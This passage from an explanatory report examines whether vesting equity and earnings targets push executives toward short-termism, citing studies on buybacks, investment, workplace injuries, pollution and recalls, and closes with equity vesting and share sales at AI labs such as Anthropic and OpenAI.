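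Vesting also makes departures more likely, so a firm might do badly after an acquisition because the person who planned it has left, rather than because that person planned it to raise the share price.

Low later returns also suggest that investors fail to allow for vesting. In Stein's model, investors do allow for it and pay the right price on average, so the shares should not do badly afterwards. Executives could then be just as myopic without later returns being low.

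### Why the British study found no abuse

In 2017 the British government commissioned a study because ministers worried that executives were using buybacks to meet pay targets and leaving companies with too little investment. PwC's *Share Repurchases, Executive Pay and Investment* (2019), on which Edmans advised, covered the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange from 2007 to 2017 and found no evidence that either was happening systematically.

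The study focused on targets for earnings per share, which 56% of these companies used in long-term incentive plans in 2016. A buyback raises earnings per share if the company's earnings yield (earnings per share divided by the share price) is higher than the after-tax interest rate it gives up on the cash. Suppose a company earns £100 million and has 100 million shares priced at £10 each. If it spends £50 million buying back 5 million shares and loses £1 million of after-tax interest, its earnings per share rise from £1.00 to £1.04 (£99 million divided by 95 million shares).

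PwC calculated what each company's earnings per share would have been without its buybacks. No company met a target that it would have missed without them. Of the ten companies that missed their targets most narrowly, buybacks had a negligible effect at nine. The tenth fell short despite making one of the largest buybacks in the data.

There was weak evidence, significant only at the 10% level, that companies on course to miss a target bought back more shares, and a few large buybacks accounted for the difference. Companies that would have just missed a target without a buyback did not cut investment more than those that would have just met it.

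These results are consistent with the American ones, because the two studies test different motives. A British executive could time a buyback to sell newly vested shares at a higher price, and a test based on earnings targets would not detect it. Targets also give executives less reason to inflate this year's earnings at next year's expense. British chief executives typically have three awards running at once, each depending on earnings in a different year, so doing this helps one award and hurts the next. It also raises the baseline from which the company will measure growth for a new award.

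An effect as small as the American one would also be hard to find in the British data. Edmans and colleagues used about 280,000 monthly observations to detect a 1.2-percentage-point rise in the chance of a buyback, while PwC had yearly data on a few hundred companies. British companies also spend about a third as much on buybacks as American companies do, relative to their market value, and must ask shareholders to approve large ones.

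PwC considers its findings consistent with the American research, which linked buybacks to vesting equity but found small effects. London Business School made a broader claim when it announced the results, stating that buybacks do not inflate executive pay. Evidence about earnings targets cannot support that claim, because executives can also profit by selling shares at a higher price.

PwC also surveyed 73 senior executives, who rated incentive-plan targets at about 1.5 out of 5 for importance in buyback decisions, compared with about 3 for the share price and the supply of good investments. Executives have a reason to play down their own pay as a motive, and only about 14% of those who received the survey electronically replied.

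In the study, companies with earnings-per-share targets invested about a fifth less than others, although not every method confirmed this. The targets may have discouraged investment, or companies that already planned to invest less may have been more likely to adopt them.

A follow-up, the UK government's *Executive Pay and Investment in the UK*, tracked a wider group of listed companies from 2013 to 2019. London Business School's account reports no systematic sign that executive pay caused companies to invest too little. It suggests that the minimum targets may have been so easy that chief executives had little need to cut investment to meet them.

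## What executives say, and how listed firms compare with private ones

In a survey reported in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), about 80% of finance chiefs said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. In answer to a separate question, 78% said they would give up some of the company's long-term value for smoother earnings.

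These answers cover only what executives say they are willing to do, so researchers have also compared the behaviour of listed firms with that of private ones, which have no daily share price to protect. The best-known comparison found that listed firms invest less, but other studies found the opposite. Economists also disagree about whether short-termism noticeably harms the economy as a whole.

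### What the finance chiefs answered

In autumn 2003 Graham and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives and handed out paper copies at a conference in New York. They received answers from 401 firms, a response rate of about 10%. Their main results cover the 312 firms they could identify as listed. These were larger, more profitable and more indebted than the average US listed firm, so the sample under-represents start-ups and firms in distress. They also interviewed 20 senior executives, mostly finance chiefs.

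In one question, executives imagined that the quarter was nearly over and their company looked likely to miss its earnings target. They then rated how strongly they agreed that it might take various steps, all within accounting rules. Eighty percent would cut discretionary spending, and 55% would delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. Only 12% would buy back shares, and 8% would change accounting assumptions.

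The 80% figure is weaker evidence of myopia than the 55% figure because it covers advertising and maintenance as well as research, and the question included no mention of harm from the cut. An executive could agree and mean only that they would cancel some advertising in a bad quarter.

The 78% figure comes from a question about how much value the firm would sacrifice to avoid a "bumpy earnings path", not to meet a target. It combines the 52% of the sample who would make a small sacrifice, the 24% who would make a moderate one and the 2% who would make a large one.

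Graham and colleagues also described a project to executives. It would return 16% a year when the company's cost of capital was 12%, so it was worth doing, but it would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share. Executives gave the probability that their company would go ahead, choosing from 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average probability of going ahead | Executives answering 40% or less |
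|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 13% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 34% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 39% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 45% |

The project is equally good in every row, but the average probability of going ahead falls by 21 percentage points when doing so would make the company miss a forecast it would otherwise meet. The 59% is an average probability, though it is sometimes misread as the share of executives who would invest. When the project would cause a miss, only 18% of executives were certain that their company would go ahead, and 10% were certain that it would not.

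If executives cared only about meeting the forecast, they should have been more willing to invest in the last row than in the row above, because the company will miss by a wide margin anyway. Only 12% were. Many therefore seem reluctant to report lower earnings at any level, as in Stein's model, where every extra dollar of earnings raises the share price. Another possible reason is that a company 50 cents below forecast may have more urgent problems than a new project.

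The value the company would lose by refusing depends on how long the project lasts, which was not stated in the question. At a 12% cost of capital, spending $100 adds less than $4 of value if it returns $116 a year later, but $33 if it returns $16 every year forever.

Executives at technology firms (software and biotechnology) were more willing than others to put earnings first. Among them, 90% said they would cut discretionary spending and 72% said they would delay a project, compared with 79% and 53% of executives elsewhere. Only about 40 firms, or 14% of the sample, were technology firms, so the percentages for them are imprecise.

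### Why they care about the target

The executives' reasons for meeting earnings benchmarks mostly concerned investors. Eighty-six percent said that doing so builds credibility with the capital market, and 82% said it helps maintain or raise the share price. Management's reputation mattered to 77%, but only 40% agreed that they wanted to help employees earn bonuses. People may be more willing to admit to worrying about the share price than about their own pay.

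Several finance chiefs described a trap close to the one in Stein's model. One said that "you have to start with the premise that every company manages earnings." If investors believe that any healthy company can find an extra cent or two of earnings per share, they will treat a narrowly missed earnings target as a sign of hidden trouble, so even an honest manager has to find the extra money.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, asked the finance chiefs they interviewed whether a company about to narrowly miss a target could tell investors that it had rejected several ways to hit it because they would harm the business. None of them thought this was credible. Another executive, at a prominent firm, said the firm had four very valuable long-term projects and enough capital for all of them, but pursued only two because its finance chief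 feared missing the next few quarters' targets.

None of this ties the behaviour to vesting. The researchers' list of possible motives did not include the executive's own share sales. The interviews pointed more to career concerns, and one executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." That fits Laux's model of an executive who fears dismissal better than Stein's model of one who is about to sell shares. Fear of dismissal also implies pressure every quarter, which changing vesting schedules would only partly relieve.

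### How far to trust the answers

Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their survey measures beliefs, which may not match what companies do. Executives may misunderstand a question or repeat what they learned at business school. Those who replied may also differ from the 90% who did not, although early and late respondents gave similar answers.

The researchers suggest that the survey may understate how common the behaviour is, because people dislike admitting that they destroy value. But this assumes that executives were ashamed of these actions. Of the 20 executives interviewed, 15 thought that every company would or should take such steps to deliver earnings, provided that they followed accounting rules and did not sacrifice too much. Many considered the sacrifice a lesser evil than the turmoil that follows a missed target. Executives who regard hitting the target as good management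 have no reason to understate how often they make such sacrifices.

The survey also took place soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when admitting to accounting tricks was unusually risky. This timing could explain why so few executives chose them, and why cutting real spending looked respectable by comparison. In their 2006 paper, Graham and colleagues cite evidence that the share price premium for exactly meeting forecasts disappeared after Enron. If so, some executives were sacrificing value for a premium that no longer existed.

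The 2006 paper also asserts that companies destroy more value by chasing earnings targets than the famous accounting frauds did. The survey cannot support that claim, because it had no question about how much money any company had lost.

A later survey by the same three researchers and Jillian Grennan asked 1,348 North American executives a similar question (Grennan 2020, *Corporate Culture*). They chose between two five-year projects that were otherwise identical, one worth more overall and the other more profitable in the short term. Forty-one percent chose the less valuable project. The question mentioned no earnings target, so the result suggests that a preference for early profits is common even when executives aren't about to miss a target. But the choice was hypothetical, and the survey doesn't measure whether the preference has grown or shrunk since 2003.

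### Are private firms more patient?

Among the 46 private firms that replied to the 2003 survey, 86% said they would cut discretionary spending to meet an earnings target and 59% said they would delay a valuable project. These figures are slightly higher than those for listed firms, though the differences are not statistically significant. The result counts against blaming the stock market for such cuts.

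Only 39% of private firms thought that meeting targets supported their share price, but 70% wanted to meet them to avoid breaching the terms of their loans, compared with 27% of listed firms. Lenders, like shareholders, can evidently make managers anxious about quarterly earnings.

More recent testimony is mixed. Corporate Board Member's *Shareholder Pressure, AI And Economic Volatility Erode Long-Term Planning, Survey Finds* reports that 86% of private companies hold sessions specifically on long-term strategy, compared with 71% of public ones. The first figure counts executive sessions and the second appears to count board sessions, so the two may not be comparable. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which partnered with the magazine on the research, also has a commercial interest in the subject.

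In the same survey, three quarters of private-company chief executives expected their long-term plans to include a sale, a listing or a private equity deal. Tony Jace, who ran a private training company for nearly two decades, described weekly calls with its owners and warned that some private equity firms plan to sell within about four years. Such owners have much the same incentive as an executive who plans to sell shares by a certain date.

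### How listed and private firms invest

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared how listed and private firms invest. Their data cover around 300,000 firm-years between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's summary, *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*. A firm-year is one firm observed for one year.

More than 99% of US firms are private and most are tiny, so comparing the averages for listed and private firms would mainly show how large companies differ from small ones. The researchers compared listed firms with private firms that looked similar. They assumed that private firms with few owners face less short-term pressure. Such owners often run the business themselves or know it well, so they can tell whether profits are low because of a good investment or because the business did badly that year.

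They found that listed firms invested substantially less than private ones and responded less when opportunities changed. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose sales growth rises by 10 percentage points at two similar firms. If the private firm then raises its investment by 2% of assets and the listed firm by 0.5%, the private firm is four times as responsive. The gap in responsiveness is harder to explain away than the gap in investment levels, because a firm that simply needs less equipment should still buy more of it when demand grows.

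The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts. A general difference between listed and private firms, such as more bureaucracy at listed ones, would not obviously produce this pattern.

The main objection is that firms choose whether to list. A company may go public when it has finished building and wants to reward its early backers, and would then have invested less even if it had stayed private. Matching firms on size and industry cannot remove differences that the data do not record. Listed firms can also expand by acquiring other companies, which ordinary measures of capital spending leave out. And a private firm that invests more may be investing too much, because its owner may enjoy running a bigger business.

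Other studies found the opposite. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) examined US natural gas drilling and found that private firms responded less than listed ones to changes in opportunities. Gas prices are a clearer measure of opportunity than sales growth, and drilling needs a lot of outside capital, which listed firms can raise more easily. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman and colleagues, 2021) used US corporate tax returns and found that listed firms invested more than similar private ones, especially in research.

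A listing therefore seems both to expose managers to pressure from the share price and to give them access to money. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much capital the business needs and how closely investors watch its earnings.

### What happens to inventors after a listing

To account for the fact that firms choose whether to list, Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied only firms that had applied to do so. Some completed the listing, and others withdrew and stayed private. Whether they went ahead depended partly on luck, because firms often withdraw if the technology-heavy NASDAQ index falls while they are seeking buyers for their shares. Almost a third of the listings abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were abandoned in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst (Stanford GSB, 2013).

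Bernstein used these market movements to predict which firms would complete their listings, much as Ladika and Sautner used financial year-ends to predict accelerated vesting. Two firms with equally good laboratories might file a few months apart, and only the second might face a falling market, making it less likely to complete its listing. If their innovation later differs, the listing itself is more likely to be the cause.

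Patent quality, measured by citations from later patents, fell by about 40% in the five years after firms went public. At firms that stayed private, it continued on its earlier trend. Bernstein's 2011 draft of the same paper put the decline at 50%.

A falling NASDAQ could affect innovation directly, for instance by making it harder for firms that withdrew their plans to list to raise money. But that should have hurt their research, making listing look less harmful than it was. A more serious limit is that the estimate applies only to firms whose decision to list depended on the state of the market. The study of accelerated vesting has a similar limit, because its estimate also applies only to firms whose decision depended on an outside event.

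Shorter managerial horizons are only one possible cause of the decline. Skilled inventors left after the listing, and those who stayed became less productive. Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020) similarly found in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* that a successful listing led more high-wage employees to leave for start-ups. Staff who can sell their shares have less reason to stay, so a company can lose its best research even if no one cuts a budget. For a newly listed AI lab such as Anthropic, this is a separate risk from myopia.

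Listed firms also hired new inventors and bought innovation from outside. Bernstein's 40% therefore measures the quality of what firms invented themselves, not the total innovation they ended up with. A firm that replaces its own risky research with acquisitions may be doing so because investors can value a finished product more easily than an experiment, or it may be using its new money sensibly.

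### Whether the whole economy suffers

In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, the economist Steven Kaplan (2018) notes that critics have accused listed companies of sacrificing their future since around 1980. Yet US corporate profits were close to historic highs as a share of the economy, whereas decades of neglected investment should have made companies less profitable. Venture capital funds raised since the late 1990s have, on average, not done much better than the stock market. If listed firms had routinely rejected worthwhile projects, these funds, which finance young companies, should have earned exceptional returns by picking them up.

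Mark Roe, a law professor, makes a similar case in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018). Investors have put very high values on companies with little or no profit, such as Amazon in its early years, which they would not do if they cared only about the next quarter. Business spending on research has grown. Investment in buildings and equipment weakened after the financial crisis, but it also weakened in rich countries where stock markets have less influence over companies.

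This is good evidence against the claim that short-termism is ruining the American economy, but much weaker evidence against a short-term bias at particular firms on particular dates. High profits may reflect weak competition or lower taxes, and total research spending doesn't show what companies would have spent under less pressure. The total also depends heavily on a few very large technology companies, so it could hide cuts at many smaller ones.

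The high valuations are also consistent with Stein's model, because it predicts little harm at companies like the early Amazon, where investors can learn little about the future from current earnings.

The vesting effect that Edmans and colleagues found would be hard to detect in national figures. If all 2,043 firms in their sample had cut research spending by as much as the median firm, about $0.5 million a year, the annual total would have been about $1 billion, while US businesses were spending more than $250 billion a year on research. Larger firms would cut more, but even a total several times as large would be hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes.

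Roe mainly argues against using short-termism to justify laws that shield managers from shareholders throughout the economy, and the totals matter for that argument. A board deciding when its own chief executive's shares should vest needs to know instead what that executive could cut before selling, and whether anyone would notice in time.

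## Earnings pressure and spending on safety in other industries

A company can cut safety spending without anyone noticing straight away. Skipping a training day or switching off a pollution filter saves money this quarter, and usually nothing goes wrong. Studies of US companies have found about 12% more workplace injuries and about 15% more toxic pollution when a company only just meets analysts' earnings forecasts.

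No study appears to have tested whether injuries, toxic emissions or product recalls rise when executives' equity vests. Existing research measures earnings pressure or the amount of option pay instead. It shows that safety can suffer under short-term pressure, but not whether vesting creates enough pressure to reduce safety.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel combined company accounts with injury records that the US workplace safety regulator collected from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. The records cover injuries serious enough to need medical attention or time off work. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the sample has 35,350 observations, each for one workplace in one year, from 868 companies.

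The researchers sorted companies by whether they beat the consensus forecast by more than 2 cents a share, met it or beat it by up to 2 cents, narrowly missed it, or missed it badly. Companies that strain to reach a target often end up just above it, so the researchers treated companies that met or just beat the forecast as the most likely to have been under pressure.

The median workplace at those companies had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees a year, compared with 3.69 elsewhere, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjusting for other differences between workplaces and companies, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 5% to 15% higher, or about 12% overall.

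This method identifies pressure only by whether a company met the forecast. Some companies probably landed just above the forecast by luck, and some that narrowly missed it had probably cut corners too. Both would make the measured gap smaller than the true effect of pressure. A surge in orders could make the gap larger, because it might lead a company to rush its staff and also help it meet the forecast. But a surge should also help companies beat forecasts comfortably, and companies that did so had fewer injuries.

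The injury data are also yearly, so they cannot show whether accidents cluster in the weeks before a quarter ends.

### Less spending or harder work

Pressure can cause injuries even if the safety budget stays the same, because people who work faster or longer have more accidents. Caskey and Ozel found signs of both heavier workloads and lower spending. At companies that just met forecasts, a 10% rise in output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, relative to other companies. If this estimate is right, output per employee would have to more than double to explain the whole 12% gap, so workload probably explains only part of it. But output per employee is a rough measure of workload and may understate the effect of rushing.

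The evidence on spending is less direct because companies do not report safety spending separately. The researchers instead used discretionary spending per employee, which also covers many other things. At companies that just met forecasts, injuries rose when this spending was unusually low. Cuts to training, supervision and maintenance could explain the rise, but so could cuts to administrative staff that left the remaining employees with more work.

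Other research suggests that a lack of money can harm safety even without an earnings target. A 2016 study by Cohn and Wardlaw, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found higher injury rates at companies with weaker cash flow or more debt. It also found that a company's value falls when its injury rate rises. If the injuries cause the drop in value, shareholders lose from them too, which is hard to reconcile with the efficiency hypothesis.

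### Pollution control as a cost to cut

*Meet, Beat, and Pollute* (2022), by Thomas, Yao, Zhang and Zhu, is one of the follow-up studies that UCLA Anderson Review lists. It uses US plants' annual reports of toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 559 companies from 1994 to 2018. As Edmans and colleagues did, it compares each company with itself in other years.

Releases were about 15% higher in years when a company met the consensus forecast or beat it by up to 2 cents. For a company with average releases of 1.3 million pounds a year, that is an extra 194,000 pounds. Companies that beat the forecast comfortably or missed it badly did not release significantly more than those that just missed.

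The paper illustrates the incentive with Texas Instruments, a chipmaker that barely met its earnings forecast in 2009. That year it released an extra 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic by-product of etching silicon. Plants usually remove this gas with scrubbers, which they can switch off and on again. Treating the extra gas, at an estimated $20.6 million a ton, would have lowered pre-tax earnings by about 10 cents a share. But the researchers inferred that cost from data on another chipmaker, Intel, and warn that it may not apply to Texas Instruments.

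There is fairly good evidence that plants polluted more because companies spent less on pollution control, rather than because the plants were busier. Busier plants should have produced more, but plant records show no unusual increase in output. Production costs fell relative to sales, as they would if companies spent less on running their pollution controls. Pollution also rose only at companies whose costs adjust easily to activity, which can save money quickly by turning equipment off. The researchers could not observe spending on pollution control directly, so this remains an inference.

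The same companies did not significantly reduce research, advertising or administrative spending. In this sample, pollution control seems to have been the easiest cost to cut. A company's research budget therefore may not show whether it is protecting its safety work.

### When cutting safety becomes expensive

Companies cut safety spending less where someone holds them accountable for injuries. Among companies that only just met earnings forecasts, injury rates were 6.4% lower at workplaces where unions had a larger presence. They were 4.8% lower in states where employers pay high premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured staff. Companies that did more business with government also had fewer injuries, probably because agencies can refuse bids from firms with poor safety records.

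CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary by Caskey and Ozel, suggests that managers under earnings pressure overlook safety more than they deliberately sacrifice it. Injury costs are often indirect and delayed, while the earnings target is immediate. Unions and high insurance premiums make those costs harder to ignore. But managers who weighed the savings against the costs would respond to unions and premiums in the same way, so the results cannot show whether managers overlook safety or knowingly sacrifice it.

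Close monitoring seems to have a similar effect on pollution. Thomas and colleagues found no increase in ozone, lead or sulphur dioxide, three pollutants that US authorities monitor in the air in real time. Plants that had recently faced enforcement action also increased their releases less than others. The extra pollution went into the air, perhaps because airborne toxins are harder to see and trace than water pollution or solid waste, neither of which rose significantly.

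A study by Welker, Zhang and colleagues, summarized by the Smith School of Business, linked earnings pressure in China to higher sulphur dioxide emissions. Thomas and colleagues note that this held only for companies owned by the central government, which may be largely exempt from local enforcement. Private Chinese companies, like American ones, did not emit more under earnings pressure.

Companies with high environmental ratings polluted less on average, but they increased their pollution by more than other companies did when they just met earnings forecasts. Thomas and colleagues suggest that this is because regulators and customers are more likely to forgive one bad year from a company with a clean record.

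Investors' attention can also reduce pollution. In *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Jing, Keasey and colleagues (2024) found that toxic emissions rose when companies lost analyst coverage, especially where regulators monitored them less strictly. After losing coverage, companies faced fewer environmental questions on calls with analysts and invested less in reducing pollution. Analysts' questions may therefore discourage pollution, even if their forecasts tempt managers to pollute.

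Even an approaching sale can improve safety if the buyer will inspect the record. UCLA Anderson Review describes 2020 research that found injury rates fell at listed companies in the two years after private equity firms bought them. It suggests that the new owners wanted a clean record to show future investors. This fits Stein's argument that a seller gains from a cut only if buyers cannot see what the company has given up.

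### Option pay, recalls and risk-taking

Stock options can make executives less careful even if the safety budget is not cut. Holders do not have to exercise their options if the share price falls, so a gamble can appeal to them even when its average result is poor.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, studied data from 2004 to 2011 on 386 chief executives of food, consumer product, drug and medical device companies that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. They calculated the share of each executive's pay that came from options over two years, then counted the following year's recalls of products that could cause death, serious harm, or temporary or reversible illness.

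Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a product recall, and had more of them. The link was weaker for chief executives who had been in the job longer, and Adam Wowak called founders "more or less immune" in *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015), a university news article. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, suggests that founders and long-serving executives tend to own a lot of stock and to see their reputations as tied to the company's.

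The researchers attribute the recalls to aggressive decisions about how to design, make and distribute products. They did not show that companies spent less on safety. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, since a company must find a fault before it can recall the product, and a careful company may find more faults.

The study's timing does not fit an explanation based on vesting. It valued options when the company granted them and looked for recalls the next year, when many of the options had probably not yet vested. Executives whose options had not vested would have had little to sell. The study also did not examine restricted stock, whose holders lose money when the share price falls.

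Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024), in *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, used a more direct measure of the incentive to take risks. This measure, vega, is the amount by which an executive's wealth rises when the share price becomes more volatile. In a sample of 1,916 US companies from 2000 to 2018, a one-standard-deviation rise in the chief executive's vega was associated with 6.7% more official violations of safety and labour rules. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so this is about one extra violation per company every 37 years.

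They traced the violations to both lower discretionary spending and heavier workloads. They found that violations fell after FAS 123-R led companies to grant fewer options. The rule also led to accelerated vesting, which should have made executives more short-sighted, so the fall probably reflects weaker incentives to take risks. That makes it weak evidence about how vesting dates affect violations.

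Companies with more violations were also more profitable. The safety cuts in any of these studies may therefore have benefited shareholders even in the long run, if the harm fell on workers or neighbours. Such cuts would not be myopic, and longer vesting periods for executives would not prevent them.

Equity for ordinary staff may have the opposite effect. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* reports that companies that gave options to ordinary employees had fewer injuries, apparently because staff stayed longer and cooperated more. People who do dangerous work also have their own reasons to care about safety, which a chief executive may not share.

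### The nearest evidence on vesting dates

Fu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Horizon to Sustainability*, come closest to testing vesting directly. They estimated how much of each chief executive's equity was due to vest in a given year and compared it with the company's social responsibility rating that year. Ratings were lower when more equity was due to vest.

The rating is the number of a company's strengths minus the number of its weaknesses in six areas, including the environment, employee relations, community work, diversity, and product quality and safety, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a company cut safety spending or that anyone was harmed. Companies were more likely to disclose charitable donations when more equity vested. Executives about to sell shares may therefore publicize good works while doing fewer of them, but the study did not test this.

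The size of the effect is unclear. As printed, the main estimate implies that doubling the value of vesting equity lowers the rating by 0.69 points, although the average rating is only 0.905. The paper also measures vesting equity as a fraction of the executive's pay, and the labels on the two results are probably swapped. If so, doubling the value lowers the rating by only about 0.04 points.

Fu and colleagues also looked at how long chief executives waited for their pay on average, counting salary and bonuses as immediate. Companies where the average wait was a year longer had direct carbon emissions about 4.5% lower relative to sales. This finding covers emissions themselves and not just ratings, but it concerns the average wait for pay rather than the date on which equity vests. The longer wait also may not have caused the lower emissions, since a board that plans for the long term might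 choose both slower vesting and cleaner technology.

Two earlier findings can be combined to estimate roughly how much vesting might affect injuries through earnings targets. In the study by Edmans and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity made a company 0.3 to 4 percentage points more likely to just beat its forecast. If just meeting or beating a forecast raises injuries by 12%, that rise in vesting would increase injuries by between 0.04% and 0.5%. At a workplace with 37 injuries a year, even the higher figure would mean only one extra injury every five or six years.

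The true effect could be larger, because an executive can cut safety without the company landing just above its forecast. But the 12% figure cannot be used as an estimate of the effect of vesting, because most companies that just meet forecasts would have done so whether or not their chief executive had equity vesting.

### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

Researchers can study injuries because they are common. If 1,000 companies with 1,000 employees each were under earnings pressure for a year, they would have about 37,000 injuries at the normal rate, and a 12% increase would add more than 4,000. An increase of that size is detectable even with large differences between companies.

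Suppose each company also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year. On average, the group would have one disaster, or two if pressure doubled the risk. But even if pressure made no difference, the group would have two or more disasters about a quarter of the time. A study could therefore easily miss a doubling of the risk.

The pollution study adjusts for releases caused by accidents and other one-off events, so the 15% increase it found comes from everyday operations and is not evidence that earnings pressure makes a chemical leak or an explosion more likely. Everyday harms may also be a poor guide to disasters, because preventing explosions often requires different spending from preventing falls and cuts.

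An executive who is about to sell shares also has more reason to cut safeguards when the harms they prevent are rare. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million disaster. It prevents an expected loss of $5 million a year, so it is worth having. But an executive who drops it and sells all their shares within a year has a 99% chance of selling before anything goes wrong. By contrast, if a cut caused dozens of extra injuries, they might become known before the sale.

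Penalties that restrain ordinary safety cuts work less well for rare disasters. Insurers adjust a workplace's compensation premium to its past injuries, but a company that has never had a disaster has no record of one to raise its premium, even if it has become much more dangerous. Liability can still deter a company that has gone a long time without an accident, but only up to the amount it could pay. Inspectors can check safeguards directly, without waiting for an accident.

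Fu and colleagues found that after BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the link between longer-term pay and social responsibility ratings grew stronger in oil, mining and similar industries. Executives whose pay was years away had more to lose from another spill. The finding again concerns ratings and does not show that any company became less likely to have a disaster.

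## When staff equity vests and can be sold at AI labs

Anthropic's staff could first sell shares on the open market when the company began trading on 19 November 2026, but only up to 10% of their combined holdings. They can sell more after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. The seven co-founders sold a small part of their stakes in the offering and must wait until about May 2027 to sell more. OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend on occasional tender offers to sell shares. Its decision in December 2025 to end the vesting cliff therefore did not by itself give anyone cash sooner.

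Anthropic's terms are the best documented, because a US company must publish its lock-up terms and executive pay in a prospectus before it lists. Outsiders learn about cliffs and tender offers at private labs mostly from press reports.

### OpenAI and xAI drop the cliff

New hires at OpenAI once had to stay for 12 months before any of their equity vested. The company cut this vesting cliff to six months in April 2025 and reportedly told staff in December that it would end it. Nusca (2025) relays the news from the Wall Street Journal in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, and also reports that Elon Musk's lab xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025.

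The table shows what these policies would mean for the 4,800-unit grant used earlier, assuming it vests quarterly after any cliff. OpenAI's actual instalments may differ.

| Policy | Units kept if dismissed in month 5 | Units kept if dismissed in month 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month cliff | 0 | 0 |
| Six-month cliff | 0 | 900 |
| No cliff | 300 | 900 |

On these assumptions, the December change helps only people who leave within their first six months.

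OpenAI said it dropped the vesting cliff so that new employees could take risks without fearing dismissal before they receive any equity. The executive in Laux's model has a similar fear, but controls a budget, which most new hires do not. Nusca attributes the change to competition for researchers. Both explanations may be true, since dropping the cliff also makes a job offer more attractive. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, so small changes in vesting terms affect a lot of money.

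SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, listed in June 2026. Musk's own equity there vests on very different terms. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards in the months before the listing. Both vest only if the company reaches certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. Neither award vests on a set date, so a study that relied on scheduled dates would have to leave them out.

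### Google and Meta

Google's parent Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years. Both generally vest employees' stock units over four years and make refresh grants, so a long-serving employee usually has parts of several grants vesting in the same year. Staff can sell soon after each vesting date, subject to the companies' trading windows. The studies of listed firms fit these two companies better than they fit a private lab, at least in how staff can sell their shares.

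A chief executive's headline pay does not always show how much equity is still to vest. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai of Alphabet made $10.9 million, most of it for personal security. His pay was $213.9 million by a second official measure, which includes changes in the value of unvested stock.

### Tender offers at OpenAI and Anthropic

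Staff at a private lab can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic ran a tender offer in early 2026 that valued the company at $350 billion. Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of shares but got less because employees held on to shares ahead of the listing. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation* repeats this account, which comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

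Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO* interprets the shortfall as a sign of strong confidence in the company. Employees could have had that confidence without being patient, since someone who cared only about getting the best price within 12 months would also have waited. Waiting paid off, as investors in a new funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion by late May. The employees who waited also had more shares left to sell after the listing.

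Current and former OpenAI employees also sold fewer shares than they could have. Press reports in October 2025 said they had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI had authorised sales of more than $10 billion.

Anthropic's tender offer used the price from its previous funding round. When a company sets the price this way, good news in the weeks before the offer does little to raise what sellers receive. A manager who wanted a better price would have to impress investors during the funding round. Researchers looking for short-termism at a private lab should therefore check the months before a funding round as well as those before a tender offer.

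### Who sold in Anthropic's offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and sold most of the shares in the offering itself. The offering came to 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, and raised $93.5 billion before fees. The company received $91.6 billion of this, as Anthropic (2026) announced two days later. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, privately bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

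Existing holders sold only 23,648,646 shares, or 2.1% of the offering, and all the sellers were co-founders. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares, which adds up exactly to Anthropic's total for existing holders.

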